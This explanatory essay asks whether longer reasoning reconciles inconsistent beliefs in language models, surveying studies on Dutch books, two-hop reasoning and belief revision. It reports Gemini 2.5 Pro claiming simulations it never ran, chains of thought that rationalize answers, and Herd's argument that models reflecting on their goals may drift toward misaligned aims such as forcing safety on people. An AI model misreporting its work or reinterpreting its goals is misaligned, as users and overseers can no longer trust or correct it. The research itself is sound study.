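# Whether Longer Reasoning Reconciles a Language Model's Inconsistent Beliefs

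## What inconsistent beliefs are in a language model and what reconciling them requires

People often hold contradictory beliefs without noticing. A large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, can similarly give contradictory answers. In *Logic for Equivocators*, the philosopher David Lewis (1982) recalled once believing that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that a nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. A street within 20 degrees of east-west and a railroad within 20 degrees of north-south differ by at least 50 degrees, so the three beliefs cannot all be true.

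Lewis thought that his beliefs had broken into overlapping fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. The street's direction belonged to one fragment, the railroad's direction to another, and the belief that they were parallel to both. He never drew on the two fragments at once, so he never believed the conjunction of all three, and the contradiction didn't affect his other beliefs. (In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, but people with inconsistent beliefs don't believe everything.) Fragmentation means holding beliefs in separate sets, each used in its own circumstances, and never checking one set against another. Once the fragments came together, Lewis immediately changed his beliefs and concluded that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

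Lewis counted data banks and encyclopedias, as well as people's beliefs, among the bodies of information that can fragment. He suggested that something in how we store or use them keeps all the information from appearing at once. A language model fits that description fairly well. A question draws on some of what the model learned in training but not the rest, and rewording the question may draw on a different part. Newer models, called reasoning models, write at length before they answer. That writing might bring the fragments together, or it might only add arguments for whatever answer came from the first fragment. We need some definitions to distinguish these two outcomes.

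### In what sense a model has beliefs

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model believes anything. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) looks for both internal representations and dispositions to act. Interpretationists consider only behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) takes a version of this view from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On this approach, a model's belief about a question is whatever state of the model best predicts its answers and choices on that question, whether or not the model is conscious.

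If a system has beliefs only so far as it behaves rationally, then a thoroughly inconsistent system has no beliefs to reconcile. Smolin and Wilder treat this as a matter of degree. In each of three settings, they asked nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 16 questions about each of 500 cases. In the medical setting, for example, they asked how likely a patient was to have chronic kidney disease, whether to test the patient, and whether to take a bet on the result at stated odds. They then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, had to account for all the answers, allowing for some noise.

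For the most capable models, a degree of belief inferred from some of the answers put the others in the right order in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. So the better models are consistent enough to have beliefs in the interpretationist sense, but some inconsistency remains to be explained.

### Chains of thought and thinking budgets

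A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the model's context, the text available to it at that moment. A chain of thought is the text a model writes as reasoning before its final answer. This text becomes part of the context, so the answer can depend on it, but may not. Developers train a reasoning model to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems.

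Outsiders cannot always read a model's full reasoning. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had the complete reasoning of Gemma 4, whose weights are public, but only the summaries that Google's interface returns for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Users can often set a thinking budget, a limit on reasoning tokens, either as a number or as a level such as "minimal" or "high". A model may stop well short of the limit or reach it in the middle of a calculation. Filbry and colleagues saw models that were cut off this way give a half-updated set of probabilities as their answer. They also saw models that already had the right answer recheck their arithmetic for thousands of tokens. Raising the budget in an experiment may therefore produce no extra thinking, or extra thinking that is mostly repetition.

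### Four kinds of inconsistency

Answers are inconsistent when they cannot all be right, or when they state probabilities that break the rules of probability. The simplest case is a pair of contradictory yes/no answers. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Elbe, and in a new conversation answers yes when asked whether the Elbe is longer than the Rhine. We can tell that at least one answer is false without knowing the length of either river.

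A model's probabilities can be inconsistent even when each is plausible on its own. Filbry and colleagues give the example of two events, A and B, exactly one of which will happen, and a model that gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5. Suppose each probability is the price at which the model would buy a contract that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A bookmaker can then sell the model both contracts for 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Only one contract pays out, so the model collects 1 and loses 0.1 whichever event happens.

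In general, if the model holds $s_j$ contracts on event $j$ at price $q_j$, its total gain is

$$\Pi = \sum_j s_j\,(\mathbf{1}_j - q_j),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_j$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. With one contract on each event, the gain is (1 − 0.6) + (0 − 0.5) = −0.1 if A happens and (0 − 0.6) + (1 − 0.5) = −0.1 if B does. Had the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would have bought the contracts from the model instead of selling them. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is a Dutch book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces to Bruno de Finetti the habit of calling degrees of belief "incoherent" when they are open to one. Nobody expects a bookmaker to come round and empty a language model's pockets. The sure loss matters because it exposes the conflict between the numbers.

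The same test catches other violations. A model is inconsistent if it gives a film a higher probability of scoring at least 95 per cent with critics than of scoring at least 90 per cent, because any score of at least 95 is also at least 90. It is also inconsistent if it gives different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event.

Framing produces a third kind of inconsistency. Two framings of a question differ in wording, order or setting, but not in the facts that should decide the answer. Smolin and Wilder wrote sets of instructions that are equivalent for anyone who maximises expected value: act if the probability exceeds 20 per cent; act if a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm; take a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1. If a model orders the kidney test under one of these instructions but declines it for the same patient under another, the framing has changed its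 decision. However, a reluctance to bet could reflect risk aversion, which need not be a mistake.

Lastly, a model's actions can contradict its stated beliefs. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues tested this in November 2025 in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, using 366 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. They asked each model how likely an event was, then separately showed it a market price for the event and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027, and the market price was 0.454. A model that puts the probability at 0.3 should bet on No, because Yes costs 0.454 but is worth only 0.3 by the model's own estimate. Deciding how much to stake is harder, so whether the model picks the right side is a better test of whether its actions match its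 beliefs.

The models often bet against their own stated probabilities. In every condition, each model bet at most 79 per cent of the time on the side its stated probability favoured, and the GPT models bet on the other side in most cases. Incompetence at betting explains little of this, because every model except Gemma 2 9B always picked the right side when Pal and colleagues offered bets on a fair coin at a price of 0.25 or 0.75. The bets were not random either, because the models mostly chose the same side when the experimenters changed the payoff they were to maximise.

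Pal and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mismatch may come from how they measured confidence. Some may also come from the betting prompt, which told the model to form its own estimate first, with the market price already in view. In some cases the model may have formed a new estimate and bet consistently with it, so that the inconsistency was between the old and new estimates rather than between an estimate and a bet. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also cites earlier work in which models tended to revert to their own preferences and neglect those the user had specified, so a bet that seems wrong for the user's aim may make sense for a different one. The models were also old by the standards of late 2026: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, all from 2024 or 2025.

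A test that assumes nothing about the model's goals finds milder inconsistency. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had some condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability reflects everything the model can tell about whether the patient is ill, knowing the diagnosis as well should not improve predictions of the patient's true condition. It did improve them in all 16 pairings of model and medical task, but only modestly for the stronger models. Adding the diagnosis to the stated probability cut prediction error by about 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 5 or 6 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5. For GPT-5, the reduction was 6.2 per cent with minimal reasoning and 4.9 per cent with high reasoning, a difference well within the uncertainty.

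A decrease in one of these kinds of inconsistency is weak evidence of a decrease in the others. Yamin and colleagues found that models whose decisions agreed with their stated probabilities did not necessarily have probabilities that agreed with one another.

### Wrong answers and unsteady answers

A model can be consistently wrong, for example by naming Sydney as the capital of Australia in every conversation, however the question is framed. Filbry and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B a puzzle about identifying an invented protein from a test result. Bayes' rule (the formula for updating probabilities on evidence) gives a probability of 0.967 for one candidate and 0.033 for the other. With reasoning off, the model answered 0.643 and 0.357. These probabilities are far from correct, but they add up to 1, so no Dutch book follows from them. With reasoning on, the model worked through the formula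 in its chain of thought and reached the exact answer. Reasoning therefore made the model more accurate even though its original answers were already coherent.

A model can reconcile two inconsistent beliefs by giving up the true one. Studies that count only contradictions would record this as progress.

Inconsistent beliefs also need to be distinguished from random variation. Language models usually choose each token partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers each time it is asked. Contradictory answers to two framings of a question may therefore be due to chance rather than the framing. Repeating each question helps show whether changing the framing moves the answers more than repetition does. Yamin and colleagues did this with two versions of a request for a probability. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, switching versions changed the answers about as much as repeating the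 same version did. For Llama 4 Scout, switching changed them considerably more, so the wording itself seems to have caused inconsistency only in that model.

Chains of thought complicate this, because they vary by chance too. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate chains of thought about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each chain. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a given case came from differences between the chains. So a model's belief can differ somewhat from one conversation to the next, even when they open with the same words. Whether to call this one wavering belief or several firm ones is partly a matter of taste, but anyone who claims that reasoning has changed "the model's belief" should specify whether they mean the belief in one conversation or the tendency across many.

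### Five steps to reconciliation

Reconciliation means noticing that two beliefs conflict and revising at least one of them so that later answers agree. Lewis apparently did this without effort. For a language model, it helps to separate the process into five steps, because a failure at any of them leaves the inconsistency in place.

1. The conflicting belief comes up. A model that is answering a question about the street's direction has to bring up the railroad as well, and nothing in the question mentions a railroad. Experimenters can do this for the model by putting both matters into one conversation, but then they have tested only the remaining steps.

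2. The model notices the conflict. Lewis's three sentences do not contradict each other on their face. It takes a little geometry to see that they do, and with probabilities it takes some addition.

3. The model revises the right belief. Lewis kept the belief that the street and the railroad were parallel and gave up both of his compass directions. He could have restored consistency more cheaply by dropping the parallel and keeping the directions. Logic does not choose between these, so the choice has to rest on which belief has the better support. Pal and colleagues tested something close to this by challenging models' answers, for example by telling them that an answer was incorrect, and checking whether the answers a model was surer of survived more often. On their scale 1 means that survival always rises with confidence and −1 that it always falls. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 over four sets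 of questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. On graduate-level science questions Gemini scored −0.17, so there it was, if anything, slightly readier to drop the answers it was surer of.

4. The revision governs the answer. A chain of thought can reach a sound conclusion that the final answer then ignores. In a harder version of the protein puzzle, the summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning correctly named simulation as the way to get the probabilities. The model had no means of running a simulation. It wrote as though it had run one, and gave 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was about 0.26.

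5. The revision holds in other conversations. Chatting with a model does not ordinarily alter its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, so a new conversation starts without the revision unless someone supplies it. A model could still pass this step by reasoning its way to the same conclusion afresh each time.

Filbry and colleagues' Dutch book tests suggest that a model may complete the early steps of reconciliation without the last. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B, which is not a reasoning model, for probabilities of related future events, grouped into 30 sets. When each question had its own conversation, more than half of the sets broke the probability rule being tested for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared one conversation, the failures fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and to a single set for Gemma.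 The models can evidently do the arithmetic when their earlier answers are in the conversation, but it is less clear that they reconcile their beliefs. A model that has given A a probability of 0.6 can give B 0.4 just to make the total correct, without checking whether 0.6 was a good estimate, and still pass the test.

The main dispute about longer reasoning is over which of these steps fails. On the most hopeful view, none has to fail. Given room to write, a model brings up the beliefs that bear on a question, finds where they conflict and resolves the conflict on the merits. A second view is that the revision step fails. The model writes arguments for the answer it already favoured, and it either gives up the beliefs that conflict with that answer or never brings them up. A third view is that reasoning works well enough within a conversation but leaves the model's other beliefs unchanged.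 This is perhaps unsurprising, since no reasoner with limited time can check all its beliefs against one another.

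## The view that reasoning brings conflicting beliefs together and resolves them

The hopeful view is that a model contradicts itself mostly because it answers too quickly. Its knowledge comes from a vast number of separate documents, and an immediate answer uses only the part that the question leads it to recall. If the model can write first, it can state one fact, which helps it recall a related one, and then use both, as Lewis did once he thought of the street and the railroad together.

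### Why intermediate steps help at all

Reasoning improves answers even though it adds no data. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) traced the benefit to how topics cluster in a model's training data. One example is a question about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital but usually omits its climate, which the page on Paris describes. A model that has rarely seen the two facts together will probably do better if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

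In terms of probability, the model needs $P(C\mid A)$ but has seldom seen A and C together. If A affects C only through some intermediate B, then

$$P(C\mid A)=\sum_B P(C\mid B)\,P(B\mid A),$$

and the model may know both terms on the right well. Suppose B is true 90 per cent of the time when A is, and C is true 80 per cent of the time with B and 10 per cent of the time without it. The probability of C given A is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. Asked for it directly, a model might just report how common C is overall, say 0.4. That answer is inconsistent with what the model believes about B, and working through B removes the inconsistency.

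To test this, Prystawski and colleagues built ten artificial worlds, each a Bayesian network (a set of variables in which each depends directly on only a few others) with 100 yes/no variables. They trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on a million samples from each network. A sample listed only the variables in one neighbourhood of the network, in lines such as "X42=1". The experimenters also kept 25 pairs of strongly related variables apart, so that the model never saw both members of a pair in the same sample. Then they asked for the probability of one member given the other, in four ways:

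- In direct prediction, the model gave the probability at once.
- In scaffolded generation, the experimenters chose the variables that link the pair, and the model filled in their values in order.
- In free generation, the model wrote out variables of its own choosing until it came to the target.
- In negative scaffolded generation, the experimenters made the model fill in the same number of irrelevant variables.

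Free generation did about as well as scaffolded generation, and both came much closer to the true probabilities than direct prediction did. Generating irrelevant variables did not help, so the benefit did not come from length alone.

The benefit also depended on the training data. Intermediate steps help a model that has learned the links between nearby variables well but has never seen distant variables together. When each sample contained nearly all the variables, free generation did no better than direct prediction. When the neighbourhoods came from a different network, variables that appeared together had little influence on each other, so the model never learned reliable links to chain together. Even for pairs it had seen together, direct prediction had an average squared error above 0.05, compared with 0.003 or 0.004 for models trained on the right neighbourhoods.

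Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for variables arranged in a chain. They assumed that the model sees only neighbouring pairs and that its training pulls its estimates somewhat towards treating every value as equally likely. Let $p$ be the true probability and $u$ the probability if all values were equally likely. For a pair the model has never seen together, the direct estimate is simply $u$. The estimate through the intermediate variables is $\lambda p+(1-\lambda)u$, for some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Its error is

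$$\lambda p+(1-\lambda)u-p=(1-\lambda)(u-p),$$

which is smaller than the direct error, $u-p$, but not zero. The steps inherit whatever bias the short links have.

### Facts a model can state but not combine

The 2023 experiment used a tiny model whose "reasoning" was a list of ones and zeros. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, looked for the same gap in ordinary language models. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, which means they trained the models further on a small set of new text. The text contained linked pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Because the facts were invented, no model could have memorised where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the pairs, the training text included worked two-hop questions, which need both facts to answer.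 They tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

All four models could recite the single facts, and they did well on the two-hop questions when they reasoned step by step. Without a chain of thought, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from how the models represent the linking name. A model trained on the fact that Russ is married to Hay learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To find Hay's birthplace, it must use "Hay" as the input to a second lookup, and the internal state that produces the name may not work for that. Once the model writes the name down, it can read it back like any other word in its context.

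This explanation also fits their finding that Llama 3 8B could sometimes combine the two facts without a chain of thought when both appeared in the same prompt or training document. But Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that models tended to guess at random when the prompt contained distracting premises as well as the relevant facts.

Later work shows that models can combine facts without a chain of thought, though not very often. The current version of the study by Balesni and colleagues includes an experiment in which only the first fact is invented, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and the second is real, such as who created that language. Llama 3 8B answered about 20 per cent of these two-hop questions correctly without a chain of thought, although it could recall about 65 per cent of the second facts.

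*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) argues that the inconsistency comes from how fine-tuning stores a new fact. Shi taught Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B changes to facts they already knew, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The models repeated the new fact almost perfectly, but when asked to name the head of state of that person's country without a chain of thought, they often named the old country's head of state. Such a model has two inconsistent beliefs about the person's citizenship, and the question determines which one it uses.

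Shi found that the second step reads the country from the model's middle layers, while ordinary fine-tuning mostly changes the model's final output. Adding a term to the training objective made the middle layers represent the new country too. On 213 questions of this kind, accuracy without a chain of thought rose from 30 per cent to between 62 and 71 per cent. The same models scored only a little over 50 per cent on matching questions about facts learned in their original training.

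Two other studies treat the failure as fixable by training. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) got small synthetic models to combine facts by adding training examples in which each linking item maps to itself. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the upper layers learn to turn the linking item into an output, but combining the facts requires them to reason from it. It proposes a training method that reuses the same circuitry for both steps.

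Writing therefore seems to be one way for a model to combine separate facts, though perhaps not the only one. This is consistent with the hopeful view, which requires only that writing works. But if better training lets models combine facts silently, longer reasoning will help less on easy questions. The evidence for the newer methods comes from small models, and Shi's largest has 14 billion parameters.

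### Choosing which belief to give up

Resolving a conflict between two beliefs requires choosing which one to give up, as well as bringing them together. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) built a system called REFLEX that makes this choice explicitly. It pairs a language model with a program that queries the model, maps its beliefs and repairs them. Kassner and colleagues count the model as believing a sentence if it answers yes when asked whether the sentence is true.

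In one example, the model believed that both giraffes and spiders give live birth, and it was more confident about spiders. REFLEX prompts the model for reasons why each claim might be true, such as that mammals give live birth and that a giraffe is a mammal. It then checks whether the model believes those reasons and thinks they imply the claim. It also checks whether the model believes the negation of each sentence. After several rounds, this produces a graph with an average of more than 350 nodes per question.

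Every belief $s$ in the graph has a weight $c_s$, and every rule of inference $r$ has a weight $c_r$. These come from the model's own confidence, apart from a few fixed weights, such as the one for the rule that a sentence and its negation can't both be true. A separate program, called a MaxSAT solver, finds the assignment of true and false that minimises

$$\sum_{\text{beliefs reversed}} c_s+\sum_{\text{rules broken}} c_r .$$

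Lewis's example is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose he gave a weight of 0.9 to the belief that the street and the railroad were parallel, 0.8 to the belief that the street ran east-west, and 0.6 to the belief that the railroad ran north-south. Geometry makes it certain that the three cannot all be true.

| What Lewis gives up | Cost |
|---|---|
| The railroad's direction | 0.6 |
| The street's direction | 0.8 |
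| The parallel | 0.9 |
| Both directions | 1.4 |

The repair that gives up the least total weight drops the belief about the railroad's direction and leaves both lines running roughly east-west. But Lewis dropped his beliefs about both directions. Dropping either one alone removes the contradiction, so dropping both gives up more than necessary under any positive weights on these three beliefs. He must have drawn on something else he knew about the town.

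Suppose he also remembered a map, with a weight of 0.95, that showed the street running exactly northeast-southwest. The map contradicts his belief that the street runs east-west. If the street and railroad are roughly parallel, the map also contradicts the railroad's running north-south, because a line within 20 degrees of north-south is at least 25 degrees off northeast-southwest. The repair that gives up the least total weight is now the one Lewis made, at 1.4, so the belief about the street's direction is dropped. The next best repair, which drops the map and the railroad's direction, gives up 1.55.

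The solver's answer is also only as good as its weights. If the belief that the street and the railroad were parallel had been the one with a weight of 0.6, the solver would have dropped it in the original problem. And if Lewis had given the geometry a weight of just 0.5, the solver would have kept all three beliefs and dropped the geometry.

Kassner and colleagues ran REFLEX on three sets of science questions, using a model with 11 billion parameters. They measured consistency as how often the system believed a rule's conclusion when it believed the rule's premises. Consistency rose from 86–88 per cent to about 96 per cent, while accuracy changed by one percentage point at most. In one failure, the model had correctly rejected the claim that river deltas could always provide fresh water. However, it strongly believed that deltas are water reservoirs and that a water reservoir could always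 provide fresh water, so the solver reversed the correct belief to fit the two false ones.

### Whether a chain of thought does anything similar

When a model reasons in ordinary prose, the closest thing it has to a solver is backtracking, where it abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) describes reasoning models' chains of thought as a mixture of hypotheses, calculations, revisions and checks. *When2Think* (2026) describes an earlier method that treats words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" as rough signs of a change of direction.

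Backtracking could resolve a conflict between beliefs. A model might write that the street runs east-west and the railroad north-south, recall that the two are parallel, write "Wait", and reconsider one of the directions. That would be a real reconciliation, but REFLEX's solver compares every possible repair, whereas a model that revises one claim at a time may stop at the first revision that removes the contradiction. The written reasoning also doesn't add up the penalties for each repair, although the model's confidence in each claim presumably affects which one it reconsiders.

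A "Wait" also doesn't show that the model found a conflict. The model may be about to repeat a calculation that was right the first time, as some of the models that Filbry and colleagues tested did at great length. A better test would measure a model's confidence in several conflicting claims before it reasons, then check whether it abandons the one it was least confident in. Pal and colleagues came close to this when they challenged models' answers, but the experimenters raised the objections rather than the models.

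Developers also have a reason to reduce backtracking, since every token costs money. *Think Less, Locally* trains models to prefer shorter continuations that still reach the correct answer. This training could remove useless repetition, but it could also discourage a model from following up on a conflict that doesn't affect the answer.

### Revising beliefs as evidence arrives

Filbry and colleagues published experiments in October 2026 that give more direct evidence about revision. They used two games in which a model has to keep updating its probabilities. In the first, 20 Questions, the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes/no questions. After each answer, it revises a list of candidate animals and judges how well each one fits all the answers so far. Filbry and colleagues also asked the model how likely each answer would be for each animal, then used Bayes' rule to calculate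 what its probabilities should be given those estimates. A model can therefore do well with mistaken ideas about animals, as long as its overall judgment of each animal is consistent with its estimates for individual answers.

In the second game, ProteinWorld, the model has to use the results of up to six experiments to work out which of eight invented classes a protein belongs to. The prompt gives all the relevant probabilities, so the correct answer doesn't depend on the model's opinions.

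In both games, Filbry and colleagues measured how far the model's probabilities $q$ were from the correct ones $p$ with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_\theta p(\theta)\log\frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)},$$

where $\theta$ runs over the possible animals or proteins. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and it becomes large when the model nearly rules out something that is still likely. The answer that Gemma 4 31B gave without reasoning to the protein puzzle in the previous section has a divergence of about 0.32, using natural logarithms.

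Without reasoning, all five models tested (Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, Qwen 3.6 35B and two versions of Gemma 4) strayed far from the correct probabilities after a few pieces of evidence. A model with bad probabilities also chooses bad questions. By the end, the models' probability for the true answer was on average at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian player's.

Qwen 3.6 and the two Gemma models can also reason before answering, and all three did much better with reasoning. In 20 Questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its own estimates for up to ten questions. In ProteinWorld, the divergence fell almost to zero, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal player throughout. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

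No formula gives the answer in the harder version of ProteinWorld. With reasoning alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on it and reported simulations it had not run. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a proper simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

These results are good evidence that reasoning can improve revision, because the same models did the same tasks with reasoning on and off. The 20 Questions result matters most for the hopeful view, since it concerns agreement among a model's own judgments. But the models had all the evidence in one context and had to update after every answer. Evidence that favours one animal and then another is also different from a contradiction. Bayes' rule gives an exact way to weigh such evidence, but Lewis had no such exact rule for deciding which of his beliefs to give up.

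### The same argument about goals

If reasoning can reconcile a model's beliefs about facts, it may also reconcile its goals. In the LessWrong essay *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Seth Herd (2025) argues that sufficiently capable models will tend to do this. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability.) Herd imagines an agent sorting product reviews. When it finishes, it has to recall that it sorted them to evaluate a product, and that it was evaluating the product for a user. A system that reasons this way all day might also ask why it does what users want.

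Training may not have clearly answered that question. Developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and these aims can conflict, especially over the long run. A model might also find that it has many small goals, each specific to certain circumstances, and decide to combine them into one. In effect, Herd describes a model that reconciles its fragmented goals.

He doesn't expect this to go well by default. A model could conclude that its real goal is to follow instructions, or that harmlessness comes first and requires forcing people to be safe. Either conclusion would make its goals more consistent, but as with the street and the railroad, consistency alone doesn't determine which revision is right.

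One objection is that reinforcement learning penalizes a model for straying from its task, so training should keep it from reinterpreting its goals. Herd replies that this pressure fades once the model stops straying during training, and may be too weak in situations that give it more reason to stray. Another objection is that a model with good values will choose good goals when it reflects, as decent people mostly do. Herd agrees that good values will help, but he thinks people have brain mechanisms for keeping their values steady that language models lack.

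Herd wrote in September 2025 that he had found no experiments directly testing the effects of reasoning about goals. The closest was a 2024 study of whether GPT-4-era models moved sensibly from subgoals back to the goals those subgoals served. He also cites anecdotes, such as GPT-4o claiming in long conversations to be conscious and to want to survive. His case therefore rests mainly on the mechanism, which requires a model to raise a question nobody has asked it.

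### Combining facts on request and finding conflicts unasked

The evidence about facts is also weakest on whether a model brings conflicting beliefs together without help. A question about the birthplace of Russ's spouse prompts the model to look up the spouse. Filbry and colleagues gave their models each new piece of evidence and required an update. REFLEX finds contradictions because Kassner and colleagues programmed it to compare every sentence with its negation. When they removed the rules that do this, consistency on one set of development questions fell from 96.1 to 90.4 per cent, a larger drop than from removing any other type of rule.

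Free generation in the experiment by Prystawski and colleagues comes closest to an unprompted search, because nobody told the model which variables to write. When the model was trained on the right neighbourhoods, the variables it wrote captured the whole influence of one member of a pair on the other 70 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent when it was trained on mismatched neighbourhoods. So a model can learn to bring up what is relevant. But this model had learned only to write lists of nearby variables like those in its training samples. The samples for each model also came from a single consistent network, so there were no contradictions to find.

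Shi's models contained a contradiction. If one of them began a chain of thought by writing that the person is a citizen of Japan, it would probably name the right head of state. It could do so without detecting its older belief, which would still be there the next time someone asked for an immediate answer. A model can therefore answer correctly after reasoning without having reconciled its beliefs.

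A defender of this view could reply that most of these experiments used models not trained to reason. They could add that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems should teach a model to look for contradictions, because missing one often leads to a wrong answer and no reward. This is plausible for mathematics, but the reward usually depends on the final answer, so a model gets no extra reward for finding a conflict that doesn't affect the answer. To test whether the habit extends beyond mathematics, an experimenter would have to ask only about the direction of the street and see whether the model mentions the railroad.

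## The view that reasoning defends the answer the model already favours

On a less hopeful view, a model leans towards an answer before it starts to reason. The wording of the question, a habit of saying yes or a loose association from training determines the answer, and the model then uses its chain of thought to justify it, which is called post-hoc rationalization. A model that leans towards saying that Lewis's street runs east-west may never mention the railroad, or it may write that the railroad curves near the town or that "parallel" was only a loose description. With more room to write, it will probably find more arguments of this sort, which defend the answer better but leave the inconsistent beliefs unchanged.

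Some evidence suggests that answers can form this early. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that removing the chain of thought changed at most 20 per cent of answers in 18 of 20 pairings of model and task.

### An argument about human reasoning

The idea comes partly from psychology. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), argued that human reasoning evolved mainly for argument, both to persuade other people and to judge the reasons they offer. In their account, people reach intuitive conclusions without being aware of how, and reasoning is best suited to finding arguments for those conclusions. They cite evidence going back to the 1970s that people who reason about an intuitive conclusion tend to rationalize it rather than correct it.

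Mercier and Sperber accept that people notice inconsistencies. Someone who hears a surprising claim compares it with what she already believes. If the two conflict and she trusts the speaker, she will probably restore coherence with the least change to her beliefs, much as REFLEX's solver does. But this check protects her from being misled by other people. When she reasons alone about her own opinions, she looks mainly for reasons that support them.

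A language model didn't evolve to win arguments, so the theory doesn't transfer directly, but training could have a similar effect. In much of the text that models learn from, such as legal briefs and newspaper editorials, the writer argues for a conclusion they had already reached. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer also doesn't penalize a bad argument that reaches the correct answer.

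A model's earlier answer can influence its next one. *DERELAB* (2026) asked models whether a conclusion still held after new information arrived, and then whether the information strengthened or weakened it. It also reversed the order of the two questions for six models: Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.1 8B and four versions of Gemma 4. Some models recognised weakening evidence less often when that question came first, because in the original order, having already said that the conclusion no longer held made the right answer easy. By contrast, at least one model was worse at recognising weakening evidence after it had said that the conclusion still held.

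### Yes to both questions

In early experiments on rationalization, researchers introduced the bias themselves. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues worded prompts to push a model towards particular answers, and the model's explanations didn't reveal that the wording had biased it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful, meaning true to how the model reached its answer, even if it doesn't mention a hint in the prompt.

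Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for rationalization without planting cues in the prompts. They wrote pairs of reversed questions, like the ones about the Rhine and the Elbe, covering 29 properties such as the latitudes of lakes, the lengths of books and the release dates of films. Most of the questions were about obscure things, and the values being compared were far enough apart to give a clear answer.

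The 2026 version of the study has 4,834 pairs. It covers 15 models from 2024 and 2025, counting Claude 3.7 Sonnet three times (without thinking, and with thinking budgets of 1,024 and 64,000 tokens). As a baseline, it also includes Llama 3.1 70B before the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step.

Because a model will sometimes contradict itself by chance, Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair only if it met three criteria:

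- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. A model that says yes ten times out of ten to one question and five times out of ten to the other just qualifies.
- Across all questions of the same type, such as whether one book is longer than another, the model's share of yes answers was at least 5 percentage points away from half. The correct answer is yes for exactly half of these questions.
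- The question the model got wrong more often was one whose correct answer went against this lean.

One flagged pair involved the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina at about 24 degrees south, and the Ajay River, in India at about 23 degrees north. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 126 of 200 attempts when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, and in 198 of 200 when asked the reverse. Many of its responses to the first question argued that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other. For the reverse question, it compared the latitudes, which gave a no, and didn't raise that objection.

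In many other pairs, models changed the facts. Depending on the question, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave either Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* or Mark Z. Danielewski's *House of Leaves* as the longer book. It put *House of Leaves* at around 700 pages each time, but it gave *The Great Hunt* more than 800 pages in seven of ten answers to one question and around 600 in all ten answers to the other.

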